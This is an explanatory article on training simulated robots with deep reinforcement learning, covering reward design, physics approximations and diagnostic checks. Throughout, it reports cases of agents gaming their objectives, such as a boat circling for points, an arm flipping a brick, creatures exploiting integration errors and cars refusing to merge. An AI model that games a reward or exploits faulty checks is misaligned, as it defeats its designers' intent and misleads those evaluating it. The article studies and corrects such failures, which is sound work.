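# Brittle and unrealistic behaviour from deep reinforcement learning in simulation, and how reward shaping, expert data and motion primitives correct it

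## How agents are trained in simulation, and where a designer can guide them

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to control something by trial and error. The network picks an action, the environment responds, a formula gives the result a numerical score (the reward), and a training algorithm adjusts the network so that high-scoring actions become more likely. For robots and animated characters, the environment is usually a physics simulator, since trial and error on a real machine is slow and tends to break it. The method has produced robots that climb stairs and simulated figures that do backflips, but it also often produces agents that score well and are still unusable. Some earn the reward in ways nobody wanted, some depend on errors in the simulated physics, some move in ways that no animal or well-designed machine would, and some fall over as soon as the floor changes.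 Engineers have three standard ways to correct these problems: adding terms to the reward, supplying recordings of an expert, and limiting the agent to movements built from ready-made pieces, called motion primitives. Each changes a different part of the training procedure, which a single walking task can illustrate.

### The walking robot

The task is to make a simulated four-legged robot walk at the speed and in the direction an operator requests. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained ANYbotics' ANYmal C robot to do this on flat ground, slopes, stairs and scattered obstacles. The task remains a standard test. *WarpSAC* (2026), a paper on a newer training algorithm, includes four versions of it for Unitree robots.

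The control network receives a list of numbers fifty times a second. The list contains the velocity and rotation rate of the robot's body, the direction of gravity, the position and speed of every joint, the network's own previous output, the operator's command, and 108 measurements of ground height on a grid around the body. Training adds random noise to most of these because real sensors are noisy.

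The network then puts out one target angle per joint. It does not set the motor torques directly. A simple feedback rule, the proportional-derivative (PD) controller, turns each target into a torque:

torque = stiffness × (target angle − current angle) − damping × joint speed

The joint behaves as if a spring were pulling it towards the target and a damper were slowing it down. The joint doesn't have to reach the target, so setting a target below the ground amounts to pushing against the ground. ANYmal's motors contain real springs and follow this spring-damper formula poorly, so Rudin and colleagues replaced the formula in simulation with a second neural network that computes torques from the joint commands.

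An episode is one attempt at the task. It ends after 20 seconds (about 1,000 decisions), or earlier if the robot's body hits something.

### What the simulator computes

Between two decisions the simulator moves the world forward by 0.02 seconds, in four steps of 0.005 seconds. At each step it solves an equation of motion. MuJoCo's *Computation*, a chapter in the documentation of a widely used simulator, gives the general form (with G here for the contact matrix):

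M v̇ + c = τ + Gᵀf

M is the inertia of the jointed body and v̇ is its acceleration. c combines gravity and the forces that arise from the body's own rotation, and τ is the torque from the motors. f is the forces at the points of contact, which Gᵀ converts into equivalent forces at the joints. Once f is known, the simulator computes the acceleration, v̇ = M⁻¹(τ + Gᵀf − c), and uses it to update velocities and positions.

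Finding the contact forces, f, is the hard part and the one that matters most for walking, because these forces hold the robot up and push it along. The usual treatment of perfectly rigid contact with friction leads to a problem that is intractable in the worst case, so simulators approximate the solution. MuJoCo treats contacts as slightly soft, which makes the problem much easier to solve. Its developers describe both treatments as approximations to physical reality and acknowledge other simplifications, for example that MuJoCo assumes every object has recovered its shape before the next contact.

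Simulators also take shortcuts to run faster. Rudin and colleagues, who used NVIDIA's PhysX simulator, checked for collisions only at the robot's feet, shanks, knees and base. Any other part could pass through an obstacle without any force acting on it. A simulator without shortcuts would be too slow to train in, but the network learns only from the simplified physics.

### The objective

The standard vocabulary is short. The state s_t is everything the simulator needs at time t to work out what happens next. The action a_t is the set of target angles. The policy, written π, is the function that maps what the agent observes to its next action; here it is the neural network. (The robot does not observe the whole state. The friction of the ground, for example, is missing from its inputs. Most formulas write s for both, and the one below does too.) The reward r(s_t, a_t) is the score for one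 decision, and the return is the sum of rewards over an episode, with later rewards counting for less. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

maximise J(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ] over policies π in a set Π

E is the average over everything random: the starting position, the command, the terrain, the noise, and the policy's own choices, which are deliberately made partly random during training so that the robot tries new things. Π is the set of policies the training algorithm can choose from. For ANYmal, it contains every mapping from observations to target angles that a network of the given size can represent.

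The discount γ is a number just below 1. Rudin and colleagues set it to 0.99. At 50 decisions a second, this means a reward one second away counts for 61% of its value, two seconds away for 37%, and ten seconds away for less than 1%. Choosing γ is therefore part of defining good behaviour. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* that 0.97 helped for humanoid robots following simple velocity commands, while 0.99 worked better when the robots had to reproduce recorded human motion.

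The reward for the walking robot is a weighted sum of nine terms. The weights are rates per second, because the code multiplies each by the length of a time step.

| Term | Quantity | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity tracking | φ(commanded − actual horizontal velocity) | 1 |
| Turning-rate tracking | φ(commanded − actual turning rate) | 0.5 |
| Vertical velocity | −(vertical velocity)² | 4 |
| Roll and pitch | −(roll and pitch rates)² | 0.05 |
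| Joint motion | −(joint accelerations)² − (joint speeds)² | 0.001 |
| Joint torques | −(torques)² | 0.00002 |
| Action rate | −(rate of change of target angles)² | 0.25 |
| Collisions | −(number of collisions) | 0.001 |
| Foot air time | sum over feet of (seconds in the air − 0.5) | 2 |

The function φ(x) = exp(−‖x‖²/0.25) equals 1 for a perfect match and falls quickly as the error grows. If the command is 1 m/s straight ahead, a robot walking at 0.75 m/s scores 0.78 on the first term, one walking at 0.5 m/s scores 0.37, and one standing still scores 0.02.

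Only the first two rows define the task. The other seven concern how the robot walks. Rudin and colleagues added penalties to make the motion smoother and more natural, and the air-time term because longer steps look better. So even this fairly plain example contains a good deal of guidance, and its list is short for the field. Rewards for humanoid robots often have more than 20 terms, according to Seo and colleagues, who used fewer than 10.

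### How training searches for a good policy

Rudin and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO alternates between two stages. In the first, many copies of the robot act under the current policy while the algorithm records their actions and rewards. In the second, the algorithm estimates an advantage Â_t for each recorded action, which is how much better or worse the outcome was than a separate network, the critic, had predicted from that state. It then shifts the policy's parameters θ along the average of ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) Â_t, which makes actions that did better than expected more probable and the others less so. Once the probability of a good action has risen by more than a set fraction (typically 20%), or that of a bad one has fallen by as much, the algorithm gains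 nothing from changing it further on the same data. On seven simulated control tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 without it.

The method needs a great deal of experience. Rudin and colleagues trained the policy they tested on the real robot by running 4,096 simulated robots at once and updating the policy after each robot had made 24 decisions, which is about half a second of walking. They repeated this 1,500 times, for a total of roughly 147 million decisions, or 34 days of non-stop walking for a single robot. Training took under 20 minutes on one graphics processor, and a policy for flat ground took under four minutes. Earlier learned controllers for quadrupeds on rough ground had needed between 12 and 120 hours of training.

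No laboratory could collect that experience on hardware, least of all from a policy that begins by falling over constantly. NVIDIA's report *Isaac Lab* (2025), on a successor to the software that Rudin and colleagues used, adds that some of the most important events, such as high-speed collisions and hardware faults, are hard to reproduce in reality and dangerous to people and equipment. Fast training also gives designers more chances to correct the reward. *MuJoCo Playground* (Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual recipe as four steps: build a simulation that matches the real world, write a reward, train, and put the result on the robot. Designers rarely get the reward right first time, so they repeat the middle two steps many times, and they can make many more corrections when a run takes ten minutes instead of ten hours.

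PPO remains the default for this kind of work, although Seo and colleagues trained humanoids faster, in 15 minutes on one consumer graphics card, using algorithms that reuse old data. Even with a faster algorithm, the agent learns only from states it has visited. If it never happens to try a good movement, it never receives a reward for that movement.

### Where a designer's knowledge can enter

A prior is knowledge of acceptable behaviour that the designer builds into training. The designer can add it to the objective through any of the reward r, the data the agent learns from, and the set Π.

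Reward terms change r. The designer starts with a reward for the task and adds weighted terms for whatever else matters, as in the lower seven rows of the table. These terms change how much reward each behaviour receives but don't rule any behaviour out. Training will still produce a stamping gait if stamping gains more in velocity tracking than it loses in penalties. The approach needs no recordings or special controller, but the designer must be able to express "acceptable" as quantities the simulator can measure.

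Demonstrations, which are recordings of an expert performing the task or movement, have no symbol of their own in J, but a designer can use them in other parts of the procedure. The designer can first train the network to copy the expert and then improve it with reinforcement learning. This changes only the starting point of the search, not J or Π, so nothing in the objective keeps the policy near the expert afterwards. Some designers therefore add a penalty for departing from a base policy whose behaviour they already know to be acceptable. The designer can also turn the recording into an extra reward. Robohub's *Towards a virtual stuntman* (2018), written by researchers in computer animation, describes a reward that measures, moment by moment, how far the simulated character's pose is from the recorded one. The researchers also started episodes at random points along the recording, which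 changes the distribution of states over which the expectation E is taken and lets the agent experience the middle of a difficult movement before it can get there unaided.

Motion primitives change Π by having the policy select or adjust reusable units of movement, such as a stepping pattern, instead of commanding each joint at each instant. Depending on the design, this shrinks the set of possible behaviours or changes its shape. It is the firmest of the three remedies, because a motion outside the set cannot occur however much reward it would earn. This also excludes any good motions outside the set. The highest J within a smaller set can never exceed the highest J within a larger set that contains it, though a search through the smaller set may well finish closer to that set's best. According to Robohub, controllers with hand-designed structure are also often specific to one character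 or task, and those made for walking may not extend to more dynamic skills.

The boundaries are not perfectly clean, because every agent works within some Π, and choosing joint targets over raw torques already shapes it. However, Rudin and colleagues put no gait into the reward or the action space and used no primitives, and their robots still always settled on a trot.

A designer can also alter the simulated world itself. Rudin and colleagues gave each robot a different ground friction, between 0.5 and 1.25, and pushed the robots every ten seconds. Varying physical parameters in this way is called domain randomisation. It gives the agent information about the conditions a robot may meet, but not about which of the successful ways of coping with them is acceptable.

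### What the objective leaves out

Training ranks policies only by J, the discounted reward averaged over simulated experience, and J does not include what the designer meant. If two gaits earn the same return, training treats them as equally good, even if one is an even trot and the other a limp. For instance, none of the nine terms in the table measures the height of the robot's body above the ground, and before Rudin and colleagues tuned the weights, some policies carried the body unreasonably high or low. Zakka and colleagues make the general point that what a robot ought to do expresses human preference, and that reinforcement learning is very good at obtaining reward but often produces behaviour that is irregular in unexpected ways.

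The undesirable results fall into four groups, which can overlap:

- A reward exploit is behaviour that earns high reward as written without doing what the designer intended.
- A simulator exploit is behaviour that works only because the simulated physics is wrong.
- Unnatural motion completes the task but is jerky, asymmetric, wasteful or unlike that of any comparable body.
- A brittle policy succeeds under its training conditions and fails under small changes to them.

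## Recognising exploits and unnatural motion, and finding their cause

Each group needs a different repair. A reward exploit requires a change to the reward, a simulator exploit requires a change to the physics, and unnatural motion requires more guidance on how to move. Brittle policies need separate tests. An engineer who mistakes a simulator exploit for a reward exploit can spend weeks adding penalties to the reward when the fault is in the collision code.

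### Reward exploits

In the video game CoastRunners, boats race round a course, but players earn points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on this score, which the researchers had assumed would reflect the goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but still scored on average 20% more than human players, and more than was possible by completing the course normally.

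The researchers' assumption holds for a player who wants to win, because that player passes each target and moves on. It fails because the targets come back, so the boat can keep earning points by circling, whereas completing the course yields a limited number. A simulated bicycle that circled its goal failed in much the same way.

Another often-cited case is a robot arm that flipped over a Lego brick it was supposed to stack, though the best-known account of it is slightly wrong. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up one brick and place it on another. Each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. The arm learned nothing when rewarded only for finished stacks, since random movements almost never produce one. The researchers therefore added partial rewards of 0.125 per step for bringing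 the fingertips close to the first brick and 0.25 for grasping it, compared with 1 for a completed stack. They counted the brick as grasped once it was at least 3 cm above the table, assuming that the arm had to be holding it at that height. In one version of the reward, however, the program measured the height from the wrong point on the brick. Turning the brick over raised that point, so the arm collected the grasping reward without grasping the brick.

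*Specification gaming*, a DeepMind post by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), describes the reward as the height of the brick's bottom face, which suggests that a greater height earned more reward. One reader asked why the arm hadn't then put the upside-down brick on top of the other one. A co-author replied, beneath the Alignment Forum copy of the post, that the reward was a fixed amount for any height above 3 cm.

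With the weights that Popov and colleagues published, an arm could earn at most 0.25 × 150 = 37.5 per attempt from the grasping reward, while arms that stacked reliably earned more than 100. So the reward did favour stacking, but training had settled on the smaller grasping reward, which was easier to earn. Some of their other agents grasped the brick properly but never stacked it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. A better search might have led the arm to stack, but it would only have made the boat circle more efficiently, because circling earned more than the intended behaviour.

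An engineer can distinguish these two situations by calculating the intended behaviour's return under the current reward function, for instance from a scripted or recorded run. If that return is higher than the trained policy's, the search method needs improving. If it is lower, the reward function is wrong and more training won't fix it.

### Simulator exploits

In 1994 Karl Sims bred virtual creatures out of connected blocks with an evolutionary algorithm, which copies, varies and selects designs by score. Reinforcement learning is a different method, but it creates the same pressure towards a high score. Lehman, Clune and colleagues retell Sims's experiences in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), which covers the work of more than 50 researchers.

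Sims scored each land creature by its average speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like crawling, but got tall, rigid towers that fell over, some of them somersaulting to travel further. This was a reward exploit and not a physics error, since a real tower would fall too. Sims fixed it by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

Some creatures in water twitched small parts of their bodies and shot forward at unrealistic speeds. This time the fault was in the physics of Sims's simulator, which used Euler's method, the simplest way of moving a simulated world forward. The method assumes that the current speeds and forces stay constant for one timestep and calculates where everything ends up. It worked well for ordinary motion, but in fast motion the forces change a great deal within a single step, and the resulting errors can build up and add energy to the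 simulation that no force supplied.

A weight bouncing on a spring (a textbook example, not one of Sims's) gives an idea of the size of the effect. Let x be the weight's position, v its velocity, ω its natural frequency in radians per second and h the timestep. One step of Euler's method gives:

new x = x + h v

new v = v − h ω² x

The energy is proportional to v² + ω²x² and should stay constant. Putting in the new values gives (1 + h²ω²)(v² + ω²x²), so every step multiplies the energy by 1 + h²ω². At 100 steps per second, a weight that bounces once a second gains 0.4% per step, which compounds to 48% over the second. A weight that bounces ten times a second gains 39% per step. A body that can turn rapid shaking into forward movement can therefore use this added energy to move faster, and selection for speed favours bodies that do.

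Nick Cheney and colleagues found a related fault when they evolved soft robots. To save computing time, their simulator took longer timesteps for robots with fewer cells, and the robots evolved to have only a few cells. With the longer timestep, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision and pushed them back up. The repeated pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. Cheney's group added damping at the ground, raised the minimum robot size and changed the timestep rule.

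Krakovna and colleagues also describe a simulated robot, from a 2019 video by Code Bullet, that was meant to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They attribute this to incorrect assumptions about the simulator's physics, but they don't identify the error, and sliding is not inherently impossible. If a real robot could slide the same way on a real floor, the behaviour would count as a reward exploit.

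Sims and Cheney both repaired their simulators, but the general problem remains because simulators still rely on approximations and shortcuts, such as the limited collision checks in the ANYmal simulation. Agents trained with deep reinforcement learning exploit such faults too. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on the Atari game Riverraid to keep a plane alive for as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some agents survived by triggering a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game ran on.

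### Unnatural motion

An agent can also complete its task in a simulator with sound physics and still move badly. In *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated five-fingered hand to move a ball, turn a pen, open a door and hammer in a nail. They wrote detailed rewards to guide the hand through each task. With one of the two training algorithms they tried, the hand reached a high success rate, but its movements were strange. It picked up the ball with its fingers in what they call a socially unacceptable position, gripped the hammer unnaturally and used its wrist oddly to unlatch the door.

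The reward was detailed enough to produce success but, contrary to assumption, did not convey how a person does the task. Rajeswaran and colleagues note that people have sound mental models of such tasks but find them hard to turn into a formula. They also concede that the quality of a movement is hard to measure, and they support their claim of odd motion with pictures and video rather than a score. Such evidence is weak for comparing two similar gaits but probably enough to show that a hand is holding a hammer the wrong way.

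If the reward measures only forward speed, a robot that drags a foot earns as much as one that lifts it. Even errors that the reward does measure may change it very little. Under the ANYmal formula, a robot whose speed is off by 0.05 m/s still earns 99% of the velocity-tracking reward, and one that is off by 0.1 m/s earns 96%. A slight lurch therefore reduces this term very little, and noise in training can hide the difference. As a result, many gaits earn almost the same return.

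Which of these gaits appears then depends on the network's random starting values, the random actions it tried first, or whichever way of moving happened to keep the robot upright early on. Once a clumsy gait works, most large changes to it make the robot fall, so training tends to refine the gait instead of replacing it.

*Augmenting learning using symmetry in a biologically-inspired domain* (Mishra, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated quadruped with four identical legs that earns reward for staying upright and moving forward at a set speed. The mirror image of any movement, with left and right exchanged, covers the same distance forward and earns the same reward at every moment. A limp on the left therefore earns exactly as much as the same limp on the right, and only chance determines which of the two the robot learns. This symmetry does not push the robot towards an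 even gait.

Mishra and colleagues give three reasons why simulated gaits look idiosyncratic. The physics may be wrong, the task may leave out things that real bodies have to do, or the simulated body may lack the constraints of a real one. A real walker would be less likely to drag a leg or flail its arms, because dragging wears the leg and flailing takes energy. Simulated legs don't wear out, and the energy used in flailing doesn't matter unless the reward penalises it. The simulator's floors are also perfectly flat and its motors respond instantly, so the agent doesn't need the safety margin that a real animal keeps.

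This list comes from reasoning, and their experiment did not test it. They tested whether adding mirrored copies of the agent's experience to its training data would help it learn. Over ten runs of each task, the quadruped reached higher rewards, usually in fewer episodes. They measured reward, not evenness of gait, so the experiment does not show whether the robot's gait looked any better.

### Why more optimisation can make matters worse

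It would be natural to expect these faults to fade as training improves. Exploits often get worse, and part of the reason is statistical.

Suppose that ten policies all have a true return of 100, and that a simulator estimates each return with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5. Each estimate is unbiased, but training keeps the policy with the highest estimate, which here is the one with the largest error in its favour. That policy's estimate averages about 107.7, although its true return is still 100. With 100 policies the highest estimate averages 112.5, and with 1,000 it averages 116.2.

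Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this overestimate the simulation optimisation bias. They describe each simulated world by its physical parameters ξ, such as masses and friction coefficients, and treat these as random because nobody knows the true values. J(θ, ξ) is the return of the policy with network parameters θ in world ξ. The designer wants the policy with the highest average over all such worlds, J(θ) = E[J(θ, ξ)], but can train in only n of them. The estimate is therefore:

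Ĵ_n(θ) = (1/n) Σ_i J(θ, ξ_i)

For any policy fixed in advance this estimate is correct on average, so E[Ĵ_n(θ)] = J(θ). Training does not fix the policy in advance, though. It picks the maximum, and the maximum is at least as large as the estimate for any particular θ:

max_θ′ Ĵ_n(θ′) ≥ Ĵ_n(θ)

Averaging both sides over the random choice of worlds gives E[max_θ′ Ĵ_n(θ′)] ≥ J(θ). This is true for every θ, including the best one, and so:

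bias = E[max_θ Ĵ_n(θ)] − max_θ J(θ) ≥ 0

The result is an instance of Jensen's inequality, because the maximum is a convex function. The inequality states that the average of a convex function's values is at least as large as the function's value at the average.

Muratore and colleagues also show that the expected overestimate cannot grow as n increases, which is one argument for domain randomisation. An average over n + 1 worlds equals the average of all the n-world averages that leave out one world each. A single policy chosen for all of these can't score higher on average than the best policy for each, so adding a world cannot raise the expected maximum. In the ten-policy example, scoring every policy in four independent worlds halves the error and lowers the average winning estimate from 107.7 to about 103.8.

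The argument has an important gap because it assumes that the real world is drawn from the same distribution as the simulated ones. An error that all the simulated worlds share, such as the error from Euler's method in Sims's simulator, never averages out, and a policy that relies on it will look good in all of them.

The same selection effect occurs when the error is in the reward, because choosing the highest score partly selects for whatever the reward overstates. A policy's score can be inflated without the policy being worse, as in the example, where the winner is exactly as good as the other nine. True performance falls only if the agent gives up behaviour that helps with the task to gain the false score.

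Pan and colleagues tested whether this happens in four simulated environments: road traffic with some automated cars, a city's response to COVID, Riverraid, and insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes. They wrote a true reward for each environment and nine proxy rewards in total, which were imperfect stand-ins for the true ones. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights. Others replaced the intended quantity with a different one, such as average speed instead of commuting time, and one measured speed only near a junction. They trained agents on the proxies and then scored them on the true rewards.

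They made the agents more capable mainly by enlarging the networks, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000 depending on the environment. In five of the nine cases the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those five it fell abruptly at a certain size. One abrupt fall occurred in a task where cars merge onto a motorway. The designer wanted short commutes, but the proxy measured average speed. Small networks learned to merge their cars, which slowed the main road slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. The cars on the main road, which were far more numerous, no longer had to slow down, so average speed rose even though the people in the stopped cars could not complete their commutes.

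The proxy and true rewards were strongly correlated in most cases, but the true reward could still fall. The correlation was higher early in training than at the end, so a check in the first few minutes of a run would have overestimated it.

Pan and colleagues tried three other ways of adding capability, each in one environment. Giving the cars finer control over their acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy stayed about level. More accurate information about infections lowered the true reward slightly. Longer training in Riverraid first raised the true reward and then lowered it, even though the same proxy had done no harm as the networks grew. In all, four of the nine proxies were harmless when network size increased, and in the Riverraid task without shooting, larger networks flew better and improved both rewards. The study supports the claim that stronger optimisation can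 turn a tolerable reward into a harmful one, sometimes suddenly. It gives no estimate of how often this happens in locomotion, because none of its environments contains a legged robot.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is completely safe to optimise. They call two rewards hackable if some pair of policies exists that the rewards put in opposite orders:

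J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

An unhackable proxy may rate two policies equally when one is better, but it never ranks the worse one higher. For example, suppose a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, including an attic, and each room is worth the same. A proxy that counts only two of the rooms is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms.

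That robot has only eight possible policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that when every policy is available, including those that act partly at random, a proxy is unhackable in just two situations: it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The proof rests on the fact that a return is a weighted sum,

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a),

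where F(s, a) is how often the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. The return is therefore a linear function of these visit counts. Two linear functions agree about every possible change only if they slope in the same direction. Otherwise some change in the visit counts raises one and lowers the other, and if the set of policies is large enough to allow small changes in all directions, it contains a pair of policies that differ in just that way. Looking only at policies that already score well on the proxy doesn't help, because that set allows small changes too.

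For the walking robot, this suggests that almost any error in the nine weights makes the reward hackable, though the proof covers only finite numbers of states and actions, so applying it to a robot with continuous joint angles is an analogy. Training may still not find the bad policies. The definition counts every reversal, however small, and Skalse and colleagues call it arguably too strict. Laidlaw and colleagues, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), use a threshold that is easier to apply. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy trained on the proxy gets less true reward than a chosen base policy, such as typical human driving. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as the less strict of the two. For a legged robot, the controller already in use would be a sensible base policy.

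The theorem is still useful for deciding where to put effort, since adjusting weights is unlikely to produce a perfectly safe reward. Skalse and colleagues conclude that engineers have to restrict the available policies, limit the optimisation, or use methods that don't optimise a reward at all. Motion primitives restrict the policies, and a penalty for departing from a base policy limits the optimisation.

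### Finding the cause

Four checks help to locate any fault when the walking robot earns a high return but something seems wrong, or before anyone trusts the robot.

The easiest check is to watch the robot. Peter Krcah, whose work Lehman and colleagues also describe, bred creatures to jump and scored them by how far their initially lowest block rose above the ground. Some scores improved nearly tenfold, but the scores did not show how. When he looked at the creatures, he saw tall poles that toppled head first and swung their feet into the air without jumping. As with the Lego brick, the program measured height from a point that the agent could raise by turning something over.

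An engineer should watch episodes across the whole range of commands and terrain, including the best- and worst-scoring ones, with random exploration switched off. If the robot isn't doing the task, the cause is a reward exploit, a simulator exploit or a search that got stuck. If it walks at the right speed but drags a leg, the likely cause is a gap in the reward. Feet that vibrate, limbs that pass through solid objects and sudden launches into the air suggest a problem with the simulator's physics.

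Watching videos of policies takes time, and Pan and colleagues tried to automate the check. Their detectors compared a suspect policy's actions with those of a trusted policy in the same situations and flagged the suspect policy when the actions differed too much. They measured how often a detector rated a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. Scores ranged from 45% to 89% across five tasks, and every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. Such detectors can help decide which videos to watch first, but they can't replace watching them.

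The next check is to plot each reward term separately, both over the course of training and within single episodes, because the total doesn't show where the reward comes from. For the arm that flipped the brick, separate plots would show the grasping reward at its maximum and the stacking reward at zero. For the walking robot, a high total with poor velocity tracking means that the reward is coming from some other term, and the plots show which one. A sudden jump in one term is a reason to compare videos from before and after it. If two gaits look very different but score nearly the same on every term, the reward doesn't favour either, and the designer must add the missing preference in some form.

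These plots only cover quantities that a reward term measures, so it helps to record others too, such as body height, energy used per metre and the time each foot spends on the ground. Training several copies from different random starting points also helps show the cause. If each copy develops its own odd gait and the returns are close, there are several near-equal optima, and chance determines which one a copy reaches. If all the copies develop the same odd gait, something in the reward, the body or the physics favours it. Every ANYmal policy settled on a trot, which suggests a common cause of this sort, though a harmless one.

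Halving the physics timestep tests for numerical errors in the simulator. The policy should keep making decisions at the same rate, so ANYmal would take eight physics steps of 0.0025 seconds between decisions instead of four of 0.005. Real physics has no timestep, so a sound gait should score about the same. In the spring example, halving the step cuts the false energy gained in one second from 48% to 22%, and a gait that depended on such energy would slow down noticeably. A large drop in return therefore points to the integration method or to late detection of collisions, as with Cheney's robots. Small changes are normal, and running a trusted policy through the same test shows roughly how small they should be. An unchanged score rules out only timestep errors, because a missing collision shape or an unrealistically strong motor is just as wrong at 0.0025 seconds.

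Replaying the policy in a second simulator, ideally one that calculates contact forces differently, covers more of these errors. If the robot walks equally well in both, its gait probably doesn't depend on a quirk of either. The two simulators may still share a mistake, particularly if both load the same description of the robot, with the same wrong mass or ideal motors. If the robot fails in the second simulator, it may have relied on an error in the first, or it may be brittle. To find out which, the engineer can slightly change the friction and masses in the first simulator. A policy that falls over after these changes is brittle, while one that copes with them was more likely relying on faulty physics.

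Any repair needs retraining and rechecking, because removing one exploit can expose another. Lehman and colleagues report that William Punch and a group of physicists used an evolutionary search to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space, which the physicists' energy model did not rule out. After they corrected the model, the search returned another excellent result that broke a different law of physics.

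## Writing and weighting the reward terms

Adding a penalty to a reward can also replace one fault with another, because training then favours whatever behaviour earns the highest new total. Potential-based shaping, a restricted form of reward shaping, provably leaves the best policy unchanged, but most terms in a locomotion reward are meant to change it. The designer therefore needs to know what behaviour each term prevents and what new behaviour it encourages.

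### A published reward, term by term

*Isaac Sim-to-Real* (Dowdy and Chagas Vaz, 2026) gives the full reward used to train the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot with 12 motors. Training with PPO took about three hours. The real robot then followed speed commands about as well as it did under the manufacturer's controller, and stayed on its feet through three kicks of increasing force. The reward has 19 terms, grouped here by purpose. The side effects in the last column follow from the form of the terms, but Dowdy and Chagas Vaz did not test for them.

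| Purpose | Terms and weights | Prevents | Can cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the command | speed 5, turning rate 5 | standing still, walking at the wrong speed | rough motion that gains a little speed |
| Staying upright | tilt −5, roll and pitch rates −2 | leaning, rocking | a body held level on slopes where leaning is easier |
| Saving energy | torque −0.0005, joint speed −0.015, joint acceleration −0.0002 | flailing, motor wear | standing still, stiff joints |
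| Smooth commands | change in action −1.5 | vibration | standing still, slow reactions to a push |
| Joint range | position limit −100, speed limit −10, distance from standing pose −0.75 | joints hitting their stops | short, cramped steps |
| Feet | gait pattern 10, air time 5, clearance 5, unequal air time −1, slipping −1, contact force −0.00002 | shuffling, dragging, stamping | needlessly high steps, one gait at every speed |
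| Other contacts | thigh −10, calf −1 | scraping the legs along the ground | avoiding contacts that would help after a stumble |

The size of a weight is a poor guide to its term's influence, because the quantities being weighted have different units. The weight on contact force is very small, but it multiplies the square of the force in newtons. A foot pressing down with 100 N incurs a penalty of 0.2, while one that stamps with 500 N incurs a penalty of 5, equal to the maximum reward for matching the commanded speed.

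The two command terms are the robot's main reason to move. Most of the penalties nearly disappear when it stands still, so walking is worthwhile only if it gains more in command tracking than it adds in penalties. In the ANYmal reward, walking gains up to 0.98 in speed tracking when the command is 1 m/s. When the command is 0.3 m/s, a standing robot already earns 0.70 of a possible 1, so walking gains at most 0.30. A smoothness penalty that did no harm at the higher speed may then be enough to keep the robot standing still. An engineer who has just raised a penalty should therefore test slow commands first.

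The timing of a smoothness penalty matters as well as its weight. In *PhySA*, a paper on smoother humanoid walking, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) write that a fixed penalty tends to destabilise learning if it applies too early and fails to correct a jerky gait if it applies too late. Seo and colleagues start with low penalties and raise them as episodes get longer, which happens as the robot learns to stay upright. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz kept theirs fixed, with a higher smoothness weight than in comparable work, and saw better performance at high commanded speeds.

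Many humanoid rewards also include an alive bonus, a fixed amount for every step on which the robot has not fallen. Without one, a reward made mostly of penalties can be negative at every step, so the robot loses least by falling immediately to end the episode. If the bonus is too large, the robot may not learn to walk, because it can collect the bonus just by staying upright.

Several terms in the Go1 table correct faults seen in earlier policies. One policy reached a joint limit for a single timestep. At an ordinary weight, a penalty on one step in a thousand hardly changes the return, so Dowdy and Chagas Vaz set the joint-limit penalty to 100, twenty times the largest possible speed reward for a step. Another policy scraped its calves along the ground when walking backwards, so they penalised thigh and calf contact.

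The foot terms interact. A robot could earn the air-time bonus by holding one leg up, but the penalty on unequal air time discourages this. The gait term, which has the largest positive weight, specifies which feet should land together and which should alternate. It multiplies six factors, so a single badly timed pair lowers the whole term. ANYmal learned to trot without a gait term, which suggests that the term isn't always needed. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz tested the finished policy but not the individual terms, so their table is evidence that the combination works, but not that every term is necessary.

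Anyone copying a published reward should also check the formulas. The Go1 clearance term is meant to make the robot lift its feet to 8 cm, but the printed expression, exp(−Σ(height − 0.08)), is largest when the feet stay on the ground. The code presumably uses the absolute difference.

### Why a robot told to stand creeps forward

The most common speed-tracking term has a weakness when the command is zero. Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, trained a simulated humanoid 1.91 m tall with the same function that ANYmal's reward uses. When the command is to stand, a robot drifting at speed v earns

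exp(−v²/σ²), with σ = 0.5.

At 0.2 m/s this is still 0.85 out of a possible 1, and Bora's robot crept forward on every command to stand.

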